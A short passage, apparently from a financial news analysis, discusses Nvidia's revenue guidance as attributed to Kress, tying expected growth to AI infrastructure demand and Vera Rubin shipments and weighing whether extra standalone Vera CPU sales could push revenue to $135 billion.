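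Kress attributed the expected growth to demand for AI infrastructure and the continued increase in Vera Rubin shipments, NDTV Profit reports. If she based the guidance on CPU sales like those in the tally, another $5 billion in CPU sales would bring revenue to $135 billion, just above the top of the forecast range. Nvidia beat the midpoint of its third-quarter forecast by more than $5 billion. But this extra revenue would have to come almost entirely from standalone Veras, and TSMC would have had to start making those chips months ago.
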